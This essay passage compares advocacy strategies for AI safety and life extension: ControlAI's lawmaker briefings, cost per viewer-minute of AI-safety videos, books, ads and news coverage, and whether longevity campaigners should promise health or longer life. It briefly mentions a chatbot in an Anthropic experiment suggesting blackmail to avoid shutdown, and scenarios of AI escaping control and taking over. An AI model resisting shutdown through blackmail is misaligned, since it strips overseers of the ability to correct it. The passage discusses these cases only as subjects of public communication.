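They conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. They declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded.

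ControlAI compares less well with the People's Pledge if only MPs are counted. It had about 46 after 16 months, or roughly three a month, while the People's Pledge gained about seven a month. But the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, early support from Boris Johnson and a public that already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's period may also have been 20 months rather than 16, since García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Its result is still impressive for three people promoting an unfamiliar idea.

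A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay that presented ControlAI's approach as a success, objected that neither briefings nor signatures show that the approach works. Better evidence would be many lawmakers making the danger of an AI takeover one of their core issues.

Some British lawmakers now publicly support tighter control of AI. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to stop anyone developing superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports ControlAI's campaign, argued for a ban in an essay for a defence think tank, saying that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order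 the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment.

In September Sobel went further, with a bill to ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI drafted this one too, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which adds that bills from individual members very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to ask him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). These 70 are better evidence of conviction than the original 125, because they asked for a specific and much more drastic measure. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In October ministers were still struggling to agree how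 far any rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda, and he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. At first sight, ControlAI's theory of change seems to be working as planned.

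The official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), attributes the prime minister's view to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and does not mention ControlAI. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) describes the institute's letter to him, which warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that control might not keep up. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools, had also just shown ministers the risks. On this account, specialists inside the government did more to persuade the prime minister than backbench lawmakers did.

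ControlAI's supporters may have made it politically safer for him to speak, but this cannot be confirmed from the public record. He proposed four guardrails, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and misuse, but did not propose a ban, which was the supporters' main demand.

*One year of PauseAI UK* describes an open letter to Google DeepMind that more than 60 British politicians signed in August 2025. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke that December in a parliamentary debate that PauseAI helped to organise. PauseAI shares any credit for these results with other campaigners.

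### Donors, scientists and state laws in life extension

Life-extension advocates have mostly relied on wealthy donors and scientists. Donors' money has paid for foundations, laboratories and companies without advocates having to win an election. The drawback is that private donors choose what to fund. Melissa King, a patient advocate who spoke at the Berkeley conference, argued that science also needs public money because private money "doesn't come in as early".

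King worked on the ballot campaign that created California's stem-cell agency, and in 2020 she led another in which voters approved a further $5.5 billion for it. Patients did much of the campaigning. The funding is one of the largest public commitments that anyone connected with the longevity movement has helped to win, but Californians voted to fund stem-cell and gene therapies, not life extension.

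A German party that asks voters directly to support rejuvenation research has done far worse. It has contested 24 elections in about ten years, and its best result is 0.5% of the vote, a tenth of what it needs to enter a parliament. Its founder, Felix Werth, values the free television time and hopes that winning more votes would give the party leverage over bigger parties.

Vitalism aims between these extremes. Its founders plan to persuade influential people and change laws state by state, which requires far fewer supporters than a national vote. A4LI's founder, Dylan Livingston, argued in Berkeley that lobbying offers the field its best return on investment. A4LI brings longevity advocates to Washington to meet congressional staff, and after its 2025 visit Livingston expected 20 to 30 more members of Congress to join its caucus. He wants to introduce a federal bill in 2027.

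The clearest legislative results are in Montana. One law extended the "right to try" experimental treatments from terminally ill patients to everyone, and a second, in 2025, set out how this would work, including licensing requirements. According to the Lifespan Research Institute, A4LI was actively involved in passing the first. That is plausible, but the institute is an ally of A4LI and was reporting a talk by its founder. Montana's legislators may also have had their own reasons for wanting fewer restrictions on medicine. New Hampshire also has a law on experimental treatments, but the advocates' contribution there is less clear.

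It is also uncertain how much these laws advance life extension. They give patients access to treatments without showing whether the treatments work. Researchers might learn something if clinics in Montana keep careful records, but otherwise the clinics could treat many customers without improving the evidence about ageing.

The life extension movement had allies in Washington, but they were not enough to protect research funding. Jim O'Neill, a former head of the SENS Research Foundation, joined the second Trump administration, whose staffing Gries called arguably "the most pro-longevity in history". The same administration made deep cuts to the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. Livingston warned that the agency's institute for research on ageing seemed to be "on its way out". Another speaker suggested lobbying Congress, which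 controls spending.

### Cost, speed and evidence

ControlAI's own figures allow a rough comparison between briefing lawmakers and asking the public to write to them. Its British supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings. Emails cost the organisation little once it has built the tool and the mailing list. García Martínez thinks they also made MPs more willing to engage, so they probably contributed more than the direct signatures. But they clearly did not build the coalition, although ControlAI partly credits them on its website.

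Briefings are therefore a cheap and fast way to win signatures. The signatures are weaker evidence about lawmakers in general, because those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and 125 is only about 9% of British parliamentarians. Supporters can also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network, another of lgonza's comparisons, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

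Appealing to the general public costs more and takes longer, but it puts pressure on lawmakers who would never agree to a meeting, and on whoever replaces them. Progress should show up in polls that ask people to rank issues, in how many constituents raise the subject unprompted, and eventually in how they vote. View counts and general expressions of concern are weak evidence, because many people already worry about AI without acting on it.

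Work with specialists and donors can be very cheap, since one convinced donor may fund a laboratory for years, but it is slow to show results. Money raised and researchers recruited are early signs of progress. Life extension work ultimately succeeds if it leads to a treatment that extends healthy life in people, and AI safety work succeeds if companies adopt a method even when it puts them at a disadvantage. If companies won't do so voluntarily, specialists will need lawmakers to require it.

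## Channels, their reach and their cost

Online video is the easiest channel to price because YouTube publishes view counts and gives video makers data on how long people watch. Publishers and cinemas share much less, and sales figures don't show how much of a book buyers read. The most careful cost estimates are therefore for AI-safety videos. For life extension, there are some view counts but hardly any cost figures.

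### Pricing a minute of attention

Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), wanted a unit of output that would let donors compare AI-safety projects, as they already can with health charities. They chose the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, a minute of watched video weighted by who watches, how faithful the message is and how well it fits the cause:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

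Dividing the result by the videos' cost gives a figure per dollar. The first three terms together give the total time people spent watching. Where creators didn't send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watches a third of a video.

Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for people with more money, talent or influence. Abramovitch expects most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggests a billion for a video whose only viewer is the US president. Qf, the fidelity of the message, is measured relative to the videos of Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video scores 1/*X* if a donor would trade *X* minutes of it for one minute of an average Miles video. Qm, the alignment of the message, runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most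 wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

To calculate costs, Abramovitch counted unpaid work at a market salary and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. For example, the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost an estimated $750,000 over two years but earned $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000.

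Good channels were estimated to provide roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage, about $6 an hour, to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos through YouTube advertising buys about 8, as did a 30-second slot at the 2025 Super Bowl, which cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. These comparisons exclude the cost of making the video and any weighting for quality, but the channels would probably still be better value even if their estimates were several times too high.

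Chen works for Manifund, a platform that has funded AI-safety videos and was considering training more creators, so he had some interest in a favourable result. But the post publishes its assumptions, and several creators soon criticised them publicly.

### Results by channel

In the discussion of the post's forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Michael Dickens ranked the channels again without quality weights, using views per dollar and a score that combined views with minutes. Those scores are enough to recover roughly how many minutes each channel delivered per dollar before any weighting:

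| Channel | Format | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | Cinematic documentary | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | Narrated stories and explainers | 35 | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute | Interviews and short films | 35 | 160 |
| The AI Risk Network | Interviews and discussion | 8 | 130 |
| The Inside View | Interviews | 7 | 55 |
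| Robert Miles AI Safety | Explainers | 7 | 30 |
| Rational Animations | Animation | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account | Short clips | 217 | 20 |

Rational Animations had the most views of any channel on the list, but it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. AI in Context ranked first on value for money despite spending $126,000 on a single video. This surprised Chen, who had expected cheap, quick videos to do best.

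Some figures in the table are badly wrong. Trazzi said that Abramovitch had undercounted his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten. People had watched about 4.15 million minutes. At Abramovitch's cost estimate of $26,000, that is about 160 minutes per dollar instead of 20. Trazzi also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's row includes all 17 million views on its channel, while the $500,000 cost appeared to be for the podcast alone. About 12 million of those views went to three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war.

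Miles made a larger correction. Abramovitch had credited him with 31.6 million minutes of viewing for $1 million. Miles replied that people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes, plus an estimated 97 million minutes of his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, and that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Those figures give 155 minutes per dollar without Computerphile and about 480 with it. Chen explained that the $1 million included the value of the years Miles had worked without pay. That seems fair, but it means that estimates for one well-known creator range from about 30 to 480 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

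The quality weights can change a channel's result just as much. Abramovitch gave Miles an overall weight of 12, which raises his figure from 30 unadjusted minutes per dollar to almost 380 adjusted minutes. He based this on an informal survey of about 50 people, all of whom named Miles when asked about AI-safety YouTubers. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch had met most of the 50 at a San Francisco venue and a regular social evening, and he accepted that this biased the sample.

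### Two films outside the table

One commenter applied the method to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about superintelligence. The film is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it,

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ ≈ 4.56 million viewer-minutes.

Shepherd won a $20,000 prize for the film. If the film cost that much, it delivered 228 minutes per dollar, about as many as *Cognitive Revolution*. Trazzi thought it might have cost less than $10,000, which would more than double the figure. But if Shepherd spent six months on the film, and her time was worth $100,000 a year (the rate Abramovitch used for the maker of AI Species), adding her time to the $20,000 lowers the figure to about 65.

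The same calculation gives a sense of scale for life extension's best-known video, an animated version of Bostrom's fable in which a dragon stands for ageing. The educational YouTuber CGP Grey released the video, which runs for about 13 minutes, in April 2018. He said in episode *68* of his podcast, *Cortex*, that he had settled on calling it an adaptation. As an illustration, suppose that it has as many views as Grey has subscribers, about 7 million. If people watched a third of it on average, they spent about 30 million minutes on it, almost as many as Abramovitch credited to Miles's entire channel.

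If the video cost $100,000 to make, that would be 300 minutes per dollar. But Grey's supporters on Patreon paid for it, so the minutes cost donors to ageing research nothing. Three years after the video's release, Clarke (2021) recommended it to effective altruists in *CGP Grey* as probably the most moving work connected with their movement, and was surprised how many of them had never seen it.

### What a watched minute is worth

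A minute of watching matters only if it leads to something else, whereas a quality-adjusted life-year, the unit health economists use, is valuable in itself. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out, not the number of malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that donors want their money to lead to thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments, but defended minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement.

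Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that donors who want viewers to act should count the actions a video leads to. His example was a May 2025 video from the YouTube channel Siliconversations about how quickly viewers could email their representatives through a tool made by ControlAI. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. Trazzi had heard from the people involved that a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video, which is less than one for every 700 views. He attributed the difference to the Siliconversations video being entirely about sending the email, while other videos usually just put a link in the description.

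Trazzi suggested replacing minutes with the number of successful requests per view, but conceded that this could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Emails are also a proxy. ControlAI's campaign in Britain took 1,000 to 2,000 emails to produce one lawmaker's signature directly. At that rate, the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures. That is still a good result for one video, but it makes the channel's lead over the others look less decisive.

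Dickens objected that counting minutes favours long videos, because the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. If everyone watched to the end, the short video would produce 200 million minutes and the long one 300 to 360 million. His preferences are therefore consistent with a minute of the short video being worth somewhat more, which he accepted when he called the relationship between minutes and value slightly less than proportional.

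Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, defended long videos by pointing out that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. He takes this as a sign that short clips have little influence on people. But much of the price difference reflects how long people watch. By Trazzi's corrected figures, an average view of his TikTok clips lasted under a minute, while an average view of the first AI in Context film lasted about ten minutes. The prices are therefore good evidence that a view of a long video is worth more than a view of a short clip, but much weaker evidence that a minute spent watching a long video is worth more than a minute spent watching short clips.

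Some podcasts pay to promote their episodes, and Trazzi warned that this distorts the results. Abramovitch replied that the costs already include the advertising, and that money spent on distribution is as legitimate as money spent on production. He is right where he had real viewing data, but his estimates can be far too high where he assumed that people watched a third of each video. A promoted view on YouTube costs about three cents and lasts about 15 seconds, which gives the 8 minutes per dollar mentioned earlier. If the video is an hour-long podcast, the formula counts that view as 20 minutes, which gives more than 600 minutes per dollar. Trazzi added that viewers of his own most popular podcasts watch only about 12% of them, so even the estimates for unpromoted podcasts may be nearly three times too high.

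When people complained about the quality weights, the authors suggested copying the spreadsheet and entering their own. Trazzi did so, and raised the weight of his TikTok account from 0.1 to about 1. He had first scored its fidelity at 0.9, then halved that after another commenter called it implausible. Chen said he trusted the relative rankings more than the value of any single adjusted minute. However, two people who know the videos well can disagree tenfold about a weight, which is easily enough to reorder the list.

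The host of Doom Debates complained that the method undervalues young channels, because their costs come before any audience they may build. Abramovitch left out future growth because every creator would predict plenty of it. But the list leaves out channels that failed, so it makes video look like a better investment than it would be for a donor choosing among beginners. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for training 20 newcomers over three months, relied on an average of about 120 minutes per dollar. Most of that average comes from people who already knew how to find an audience.

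### The AI 2027 scenario

AI in Context is the best test of whether an early success can last. The channel belongs to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Its first film was about AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. By December 2025 the film had 8.9 million views, against an expected 15,000 to 50,000, and people had watched it for 1.4 million hours. Its full cost was about $160,000, which works out to more than 500 minutes of viewing per dollar, up from 340 when Dickens did the ranking.

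The second film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views, or about 150 minutes per dollar. That is less than a third of the first film's figure, but still better than most of the list. A member of the team had predicted such a drop because a channel's first hit is partly luck. On average, viewers watched 29% of the first film and 35% of the second, so Abramovitch's assumption of a third is about right for this sort of video.

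80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its films is worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach. The AI 2027 film cost 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The charity considers the films competitive with its other work even at $33.

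The scenario was a long written document, and far more people encountered it through retellings. Spartz made a version, and the BBC World Service's video on it was unusually successful for the broadcaster. Trazzi said that he heard the scenario's authors interviewed on a podcast, then read the text, then watched two of the videos, and understood more each time. This suggests that repetition across channels helps committed followers, but adding up the views of all the versions would count people like Trazzi several times.

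The first film held its audience well by the standards of online video. On most days after the second film came out, more people watched the first than the second, though the first was three months older. By the end of the year, daily views of both had fallen to a small fraction of their peak.

### A book and its publicity

Yudkowsky and Soares's book calling for a global ban on superintelligence research came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, call it an instant bestseller and list admirers as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. On the book's anniversary, the authors gave away 1,000 electronic copies.

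A book can accumulate many viewer-minutes with few readers. Abramovitch estimates that a book takes around 1,000 minutes to read, so 4,600 people who finish one spend as much time on it as all the viewers of *Writing Doom* spent on the film. Readers have also chosen to concentrate, and many have paid for the book, which is why Abramovitch planned to give reading a higher weight than watching. But people buy books about subjects that already interest them, and copies they don't read add no viewer-minutes.

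The book also led to other appearances by its authors. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists some of those from the following spring, including long interviews with two British outlets, one left-wing and one conservative, an appearance at a business channel's summit for chief executives, and a talk by Soares at Harvard, a clip of which went viral on TikTok. According to MIRI, surveys before and after the Harvard talk found that it had shifted the audience's views on extinction risk. That audience was a favourable one because its members had chosen to attend a book talk, and the clip's viewers saw only a small part of the argument. Still, the book was producing new publicity nine months after publication, which few videos do.

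### Films for cinemas and for Parliament

*The AI Doc*, a feature documentary on the dangers of AI, had a trailer with 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026. Trailers last two or three minutes, so those views amount to at most about 17 million minutes of viewing. The second AI in Context film was watched for longer in total, with fewer than half as many views. But trailers are meant to sell tickets, and people who go to the cinema watch the whole film with few distractions. They are also harder to win as an audience, since each person has to pay and leave the house.

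A documentary can be worthwhile with a very small audience if the right people come. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reports on an example from autumn 2025. A few dozen lawmakers would add almost nothing to a view count, but any sensible value of Qa would make each of them worth thousands of ordinary viewers. Such a screening is effectively a briefing, so it is better to judge it by what the lawmakers do next.

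### Paying creators who already have an audience

ControlAI has reached far more people by paying established YouTubers than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. An episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

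Other groups have followed. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. If the projects matched the 120 minutes per dollar in Mox's pitch, that budget would buy 12 million minutes of viewing a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate campaigners and a former maker of videos about books. During the fellowship, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, but they could cover jobs instead of extinction.

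MIRI (2025) reached a similar conclusion in its fundraising appeal for 2026, where it expected to produce less new material and to help others who were warning their own audiences about superintelligence.

A sponsor gives up some control over the message. After his paid episode, Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, though he took the opposing view seriously. His viewers therefore heard a warning from someone they trusted who didn't fully believe it. That would lower the fidelity score, but Green's doubts may also make him more credible to people who distrust campaigners.

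A video's view count can depend more on its title than on how well it explains its subject. Spartz told the Berkeley audience about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then got 10 million views, and nothing else about the video had to change.

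### Advertisements and news

Paid advertisements let campaigners choose their audience, but usually hold its attention for only a few seconds. "Protect What's Human", a campaign for AI regulation, prominently featured Megan Garcia, a bereaved mother who had sued technology companies (The National, 2026). Garcia had already testified to Congress and met the Pope, so her story needed little explanation.

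MIRI's "Do Not Accept" campaign of November 2026 used a film and a website to present the race to superintelligence as a contract that the public never agreed to. MIRI's *Do not accept* (2026) lists the supposed terms, including that AI systems are already escaping control, that nobody understands how they work and that they will very likely kill everyone. Visitors to the website can open sources under each term and then add their names. MIRI made the campaign with the agency Don't Panic and planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

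rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. It does not define superintelligence, and it makes viewers sad about human extinction, which they already opposed, without showing why superintelligence would cause it. To find the argument, they have to visit the website. rcc compared this to an advertisement saying that scientists are trying to kill you, with a link to find out more.

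Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. He suggested that appeals to emotion can come first and arguments later. rcc agreed that emotion was a good approach, but thought that most people judge AI by bad customer-service chatbots and see little connection between those and the Terminator. Another commenter, Seth Herd, argued that almost any advertising is better than none, because a lack of ads suggests that few people care.

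rcc's criticism of the film seems right as far as explanation goes. A website can't repair it for most people, since only a small share of a cinema audience will look up an address afterwards. Herd's argument does not depend on anyone following the reasoning, however. If many people already worry about AI but think about other things, a reminder could be useful even when it explains nothing. Whether it is worth the price is another matter. At around 8 minutes per dollar, an advertisement costs 20 to 40 times as much per minute as a good YouTube channel before weighting, so it has to reach people whom the channel would never reach.

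News coverage can reach people without any payment, but campaigners can't schedule it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic with a warning that AI could end humanity. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) describes the online uproar and the alarm in Congress that followed. By the next day Axios had interviewed Coxon and he had a Wikipedia article. Part of the interest, which a campaign could not have bought, came from the fact that he had given up a job at a leading AI company before his shares vested. Such attention may not last. Two months later Biddulph, defending MIRI's film, assumed that many ordinary people might never have heard of Coxon.

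The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory estimated that the group's articles in outlets such as *Time* had delivered 254 minutes of reading per dollar and persuaded about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. The first figure is based on the assumption that a reader spends about one minute on a short article and two on a long one. For the second, the group surveyed people who had seen its material, found that an average of 22% changed their minds and stayed persuaded, and applied such rates to its estimated readership. It estimated readership mostly from circulation figures, which the founder admitted may be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper or visit its website never open a given article, so the true figures are probably much lower. Unlike most video makers, though, the group did measure whether people changed their beliefs.

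### Life extension on screen

Life-extension advocates have relied on other people's audiences for much longer. Aubrey de Grey's 2005 TED talk lasts a little over 20 minutes and has 4.8 million views. If viewers watched a third of it on average, that one speech drew about 35 million minutes of viewing. In 2006 he also appeared on *60 Minutes*, then one of the most-watched news programmes on American television. Such a broadcast could reach more people in an evening than the talk did in years, but few of them could rewatch or share it, whereas the talk is still online.

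In October 2017 the German animation studio Kurzgesagt released *Why Age? Should We End Aging Forever?*, followed by a film on possible treatments. The studio made both films with an advocacy group, the Life Extension Advocacy Foundation, but released them among its usual science videos. Kurzgesagt now has about 26 million subscribers, most of whom presumably came for its films on space, biology and other sciences. Releasing the films there was probably one of the best ways to introduce ageing research to people who like science but have never heard of the movement.

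The Lifespan Research Institute, the foundation's successor, collaborates with leading YouTube creators to "reach millions" as part of its strategy. It also makes its own videos and puts speakers on television and podcasts, and it wants to correct exaggerated claims about ageing research before any real breakthrough arrives. The institute gives no view counts or costs in this account, so a donor can't compare its reach and costs with those of the channels in Abramovitch and Chen's list. Collaborations were probably the best option for the institute, as they were for ControlAI, because a specialist organisation rarely has a large following of its own.

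Netflix's documentary *Don't Die: The Man Who Wants to Live Forever* (2025) brought life extension to people browsing for something to watch. It follows Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends heavily on slowing his own ageing and has become the cause's most visible and most divisive figure. Viewers who finish the film watch for an hour and a half, far longer than any YouTube explainer lasts. But the film is about one man and his routine, and someone could watch all of it without learning that ageing research needs public money. On Abramovitch and Chen's scale, it would score well for minutes but poorly for alignment, at least for a donor who wants to fund laboratories.

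### People who were not already looking

Most channels that specialise in AI safety mainly reach people who have sought them out. Trazzi got the impression from talking to viewers that they tend to subscribe to all of these channels. Dickens suggested counting only the views above a channel's usual level as coming from new people. If a channel normally gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, then 90,000 probably came from outside its usual audience. By that test, the first AI in Context film reached a great many newcomers, although 80,000 Hours also promoted it in a newsletter to 500,000 people.

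Advertisements, television, news and creators known for something else reach people who never asked to hear about the subject. TikTok does too, because it chooses what to show next. One commenter argued that a 45-second clip may be the first time a viewer has heard of AI safety, while someone who finishes a half-hour podcast is usually convinced already. The clip also leads TikTok to show that viewer more of the same. Trazzi's most popular clip had 1.4 million views. About 15% of those who saw it watched to the end, and fewer than 1%, or 11,000 people, followed the account.

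A channel's audience depends on the creator as well as the platform. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows in Berkeley, makes TikTok videos about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many live in East Africa or belong to the African diaspora. She thinks they might not otherwise hear from people who work on AI safety. Many of them would score low on Abramovitch's income-based guide to audience quality, which gives the average American a weight of about 7 and the average person in the world a weight of 1. That weighting makes sense for recruiting researchers, but a campaign that needs votes should weight all voters equally.

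Tracking searches for terms such as "superintelligence" or "ageing research" in the weeks after a film or advertisement would be a cheap way to check how many newcomers remain interested, which view counts don't measure. The check would be especially useful if the campaign ran in only some cities. MIRI, for example, could compare searches in New York, where it advertised outdoors, with searches in similar cities without the posters.

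## Longer life or better health: how life extension is worded

Some life-extension advocates promise better health in old age and mention longer life only as a side effect. Others say openly that death from ageing is bad and that medicine should end it. A treatment that slowed ageing would presumably make people fall ill later and die later, so both camps are describing much the same outcome. They disagree about which description wins more support and what people will think they are supporting.

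### The case for promising health

The Life Extension Advocacy Foundation (LEAF)'s argument, reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Thoughts on Effective Advocacy for Rejuvenation Research*, starts from the teaching principle that people take in information only if they see some benefit to themselves. Most people see little benefit in a longer life because they imagine spending the extra years in a wheelchair or a care home. Many change their minds if they hear about lasting health first.

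LEAF's second reason was that people will accept even frightening technologies such as gene editing when the purpose is to treat disease, but tend to reject them as "human enhancement" when the purpose is to prolong life. It therefore advised advocates to talk about preventing and treating chronic diseases, to present longer life as a "possible nice side-effect", and to avoid opening with the words "life extension".

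Most geroscientists, who study the biology of ageing in order to delay disease, talk in a similar way. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, researchers adopted the word "healthspan" to make clear that they wanted to extend healthy life rather than the frail years at the end. Between 1990 and 2016, US life expectancy rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women, but about a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's were years of poor health. Recent history therefore partly supports people who expect longer life to mean longer illness, though they may be wrong about what a treatment for ageing would do.

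Dylan Livingston, who lobbies American lawmakers for longevity research, recommends tying the cause to things people already want, such as independence and dignity in old age. In *Longevity Advocacy in 2025*, he says his organisation's polling found broad support for longevity when it was explained in plain language. He gives no figures or question wording, so it is hard to know how much the plain language helped.

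### The case for saying that death is bad

Bostrom argues for the opposite approach in his dragon fable. When the king's adviser on morality calls the shortness of human life a blessing, readers can see that he is making excuses for a monster. They should then ask why the same excuse is any better when ageing does the killing. A promise of better health would not solve the problem in the fable, because the dragon would still eat people who stayed healthy. The comparison does not settle practical objections such as overpopulation, which would also arise in a kingdom without a dragon.

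De Grey calls the habit of making such excuses the "pro-aging trance". In Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007), he describes arguments in favour of ageing as a crutch that lets people think about something less unpleasant. He thinks the people who make these arguments sincerely believe them. One belief that supports the trance is that medicine could postpone death without postponing ageing. He calls this the Tithonus error, after a man in Greek myth who received eternal life without eternal youth and grew ever more decrepit.

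De Grey (2008), in *Combating the Tithonus Error*, argued that it would backfire for advocates to talk about health as much as possible. A reader's comment on the Fight Aging! article quotes the central passage. De Grey conceded that nobody objects to better health, which is why researchers emphasise it to politicians. His example was the slogan on the first cover of the *Journal of Gerontology*, "Giving life to years, not just years to life". The audience misses the word "just", he wrote, and concludes that longer life is the lesser goal. He argued that because people associate health with curing particular diseases, they then favour research on those diseases over research on ageing, which is the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

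De Grey had made the same complaint to transhumanists a year earlier. Cannon's (2007) notes on the speech, *TransVision Tuesday Keynote Aubrey de Grey*, record his criticism of euphemisms such as "healthy aging". The notes include the question of why anyone would fund fixing ageing if it is not a disease.

The reader who quoted the editorial, posting as Antonio in 2017, was accusing de Grey of changing sides. Antonio summed up his newer line as "I work on health, not longevity", but gave no source for the words. The organisers of a later talk by de Grey, *Rejuvenation Technology*, introduced it with the hope that people might "remain youthful much longer", which fits either position. If de Grey did use the newer line, he kept part of the editorial's position, because he was still asking for money to repair ageing itself rather than to treat one disease at a time. But he would have been disclaiming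 longer life, which he had told other researchers not to do.

Speakers at the 2025 conference in Berkeley argued against euphemism more bluntly. According to the Lifespan Research Institute, the philosopher Patrick Linden said that even talk of healthspan makes death seem normal, and that living healthily to 85 and then dropping dead is too modest a goal. He said his father, though severely disabled, had hoped until his last day to see a tree bloom outside his window. Linden also cited a poll in which 65% wanted to live only to 85 even if promised a youthful mind and body. If this was the survey by Donner and colleagues, the result was misreported, because 65% chose 85 when promised only a youthful mind or a youthful body, and about 20% did when promised both.

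Gennady Stolyarov, who chairs the US Transhumanist Party, warned against "strategic conservatism". He quoted the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who expected slavery to end gradually but thought campaigners should demand an immediate end anyway. Stolyarov also asked his audience at the Vitalist Bay conference how many of them would have come to an event called "The Healthy Aging Bay". That is a fair point about recruiting activists, but what appeals to people at such a conference is weak evidence of what persuades everyone else. Adam Gries, who helped organise the conference, left open whether advocates should mention death at all.

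In *Healthy life extension*, Barzilai (2026) rejects the choice between health and longer life. Barzilai, a longevity physician, says his patients ask for time with their families and also fear the frailty of their last decade. He wants the field to promise more years in full health and to measure success by years of life weighted by quality. In *Life Extension Should Come with Wisdom*, Aparicio (2024) disagrees, at least about priorities, and argues that the field needs to decide whether its main aim is to extend healthy years or life itself. Barzilai's wording is more accurate for a treatment that extends both health and life. Aparicio's demand matters when the two goals compete, for instance over a drug that keeps frail people alive.

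### Whether mentioning death puts people off

Terror management theory is one psychological explanation for the trance. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by believing in something that gives life meaning, such as a religion, a nation or their own worth. When they are reminded that they will die, which psychologists call "mortality salience", they defend those beliefs more strongly. Someone who believes that a natural lifespan is part of a good life might therefore defend that belief when warned about death from ageing.

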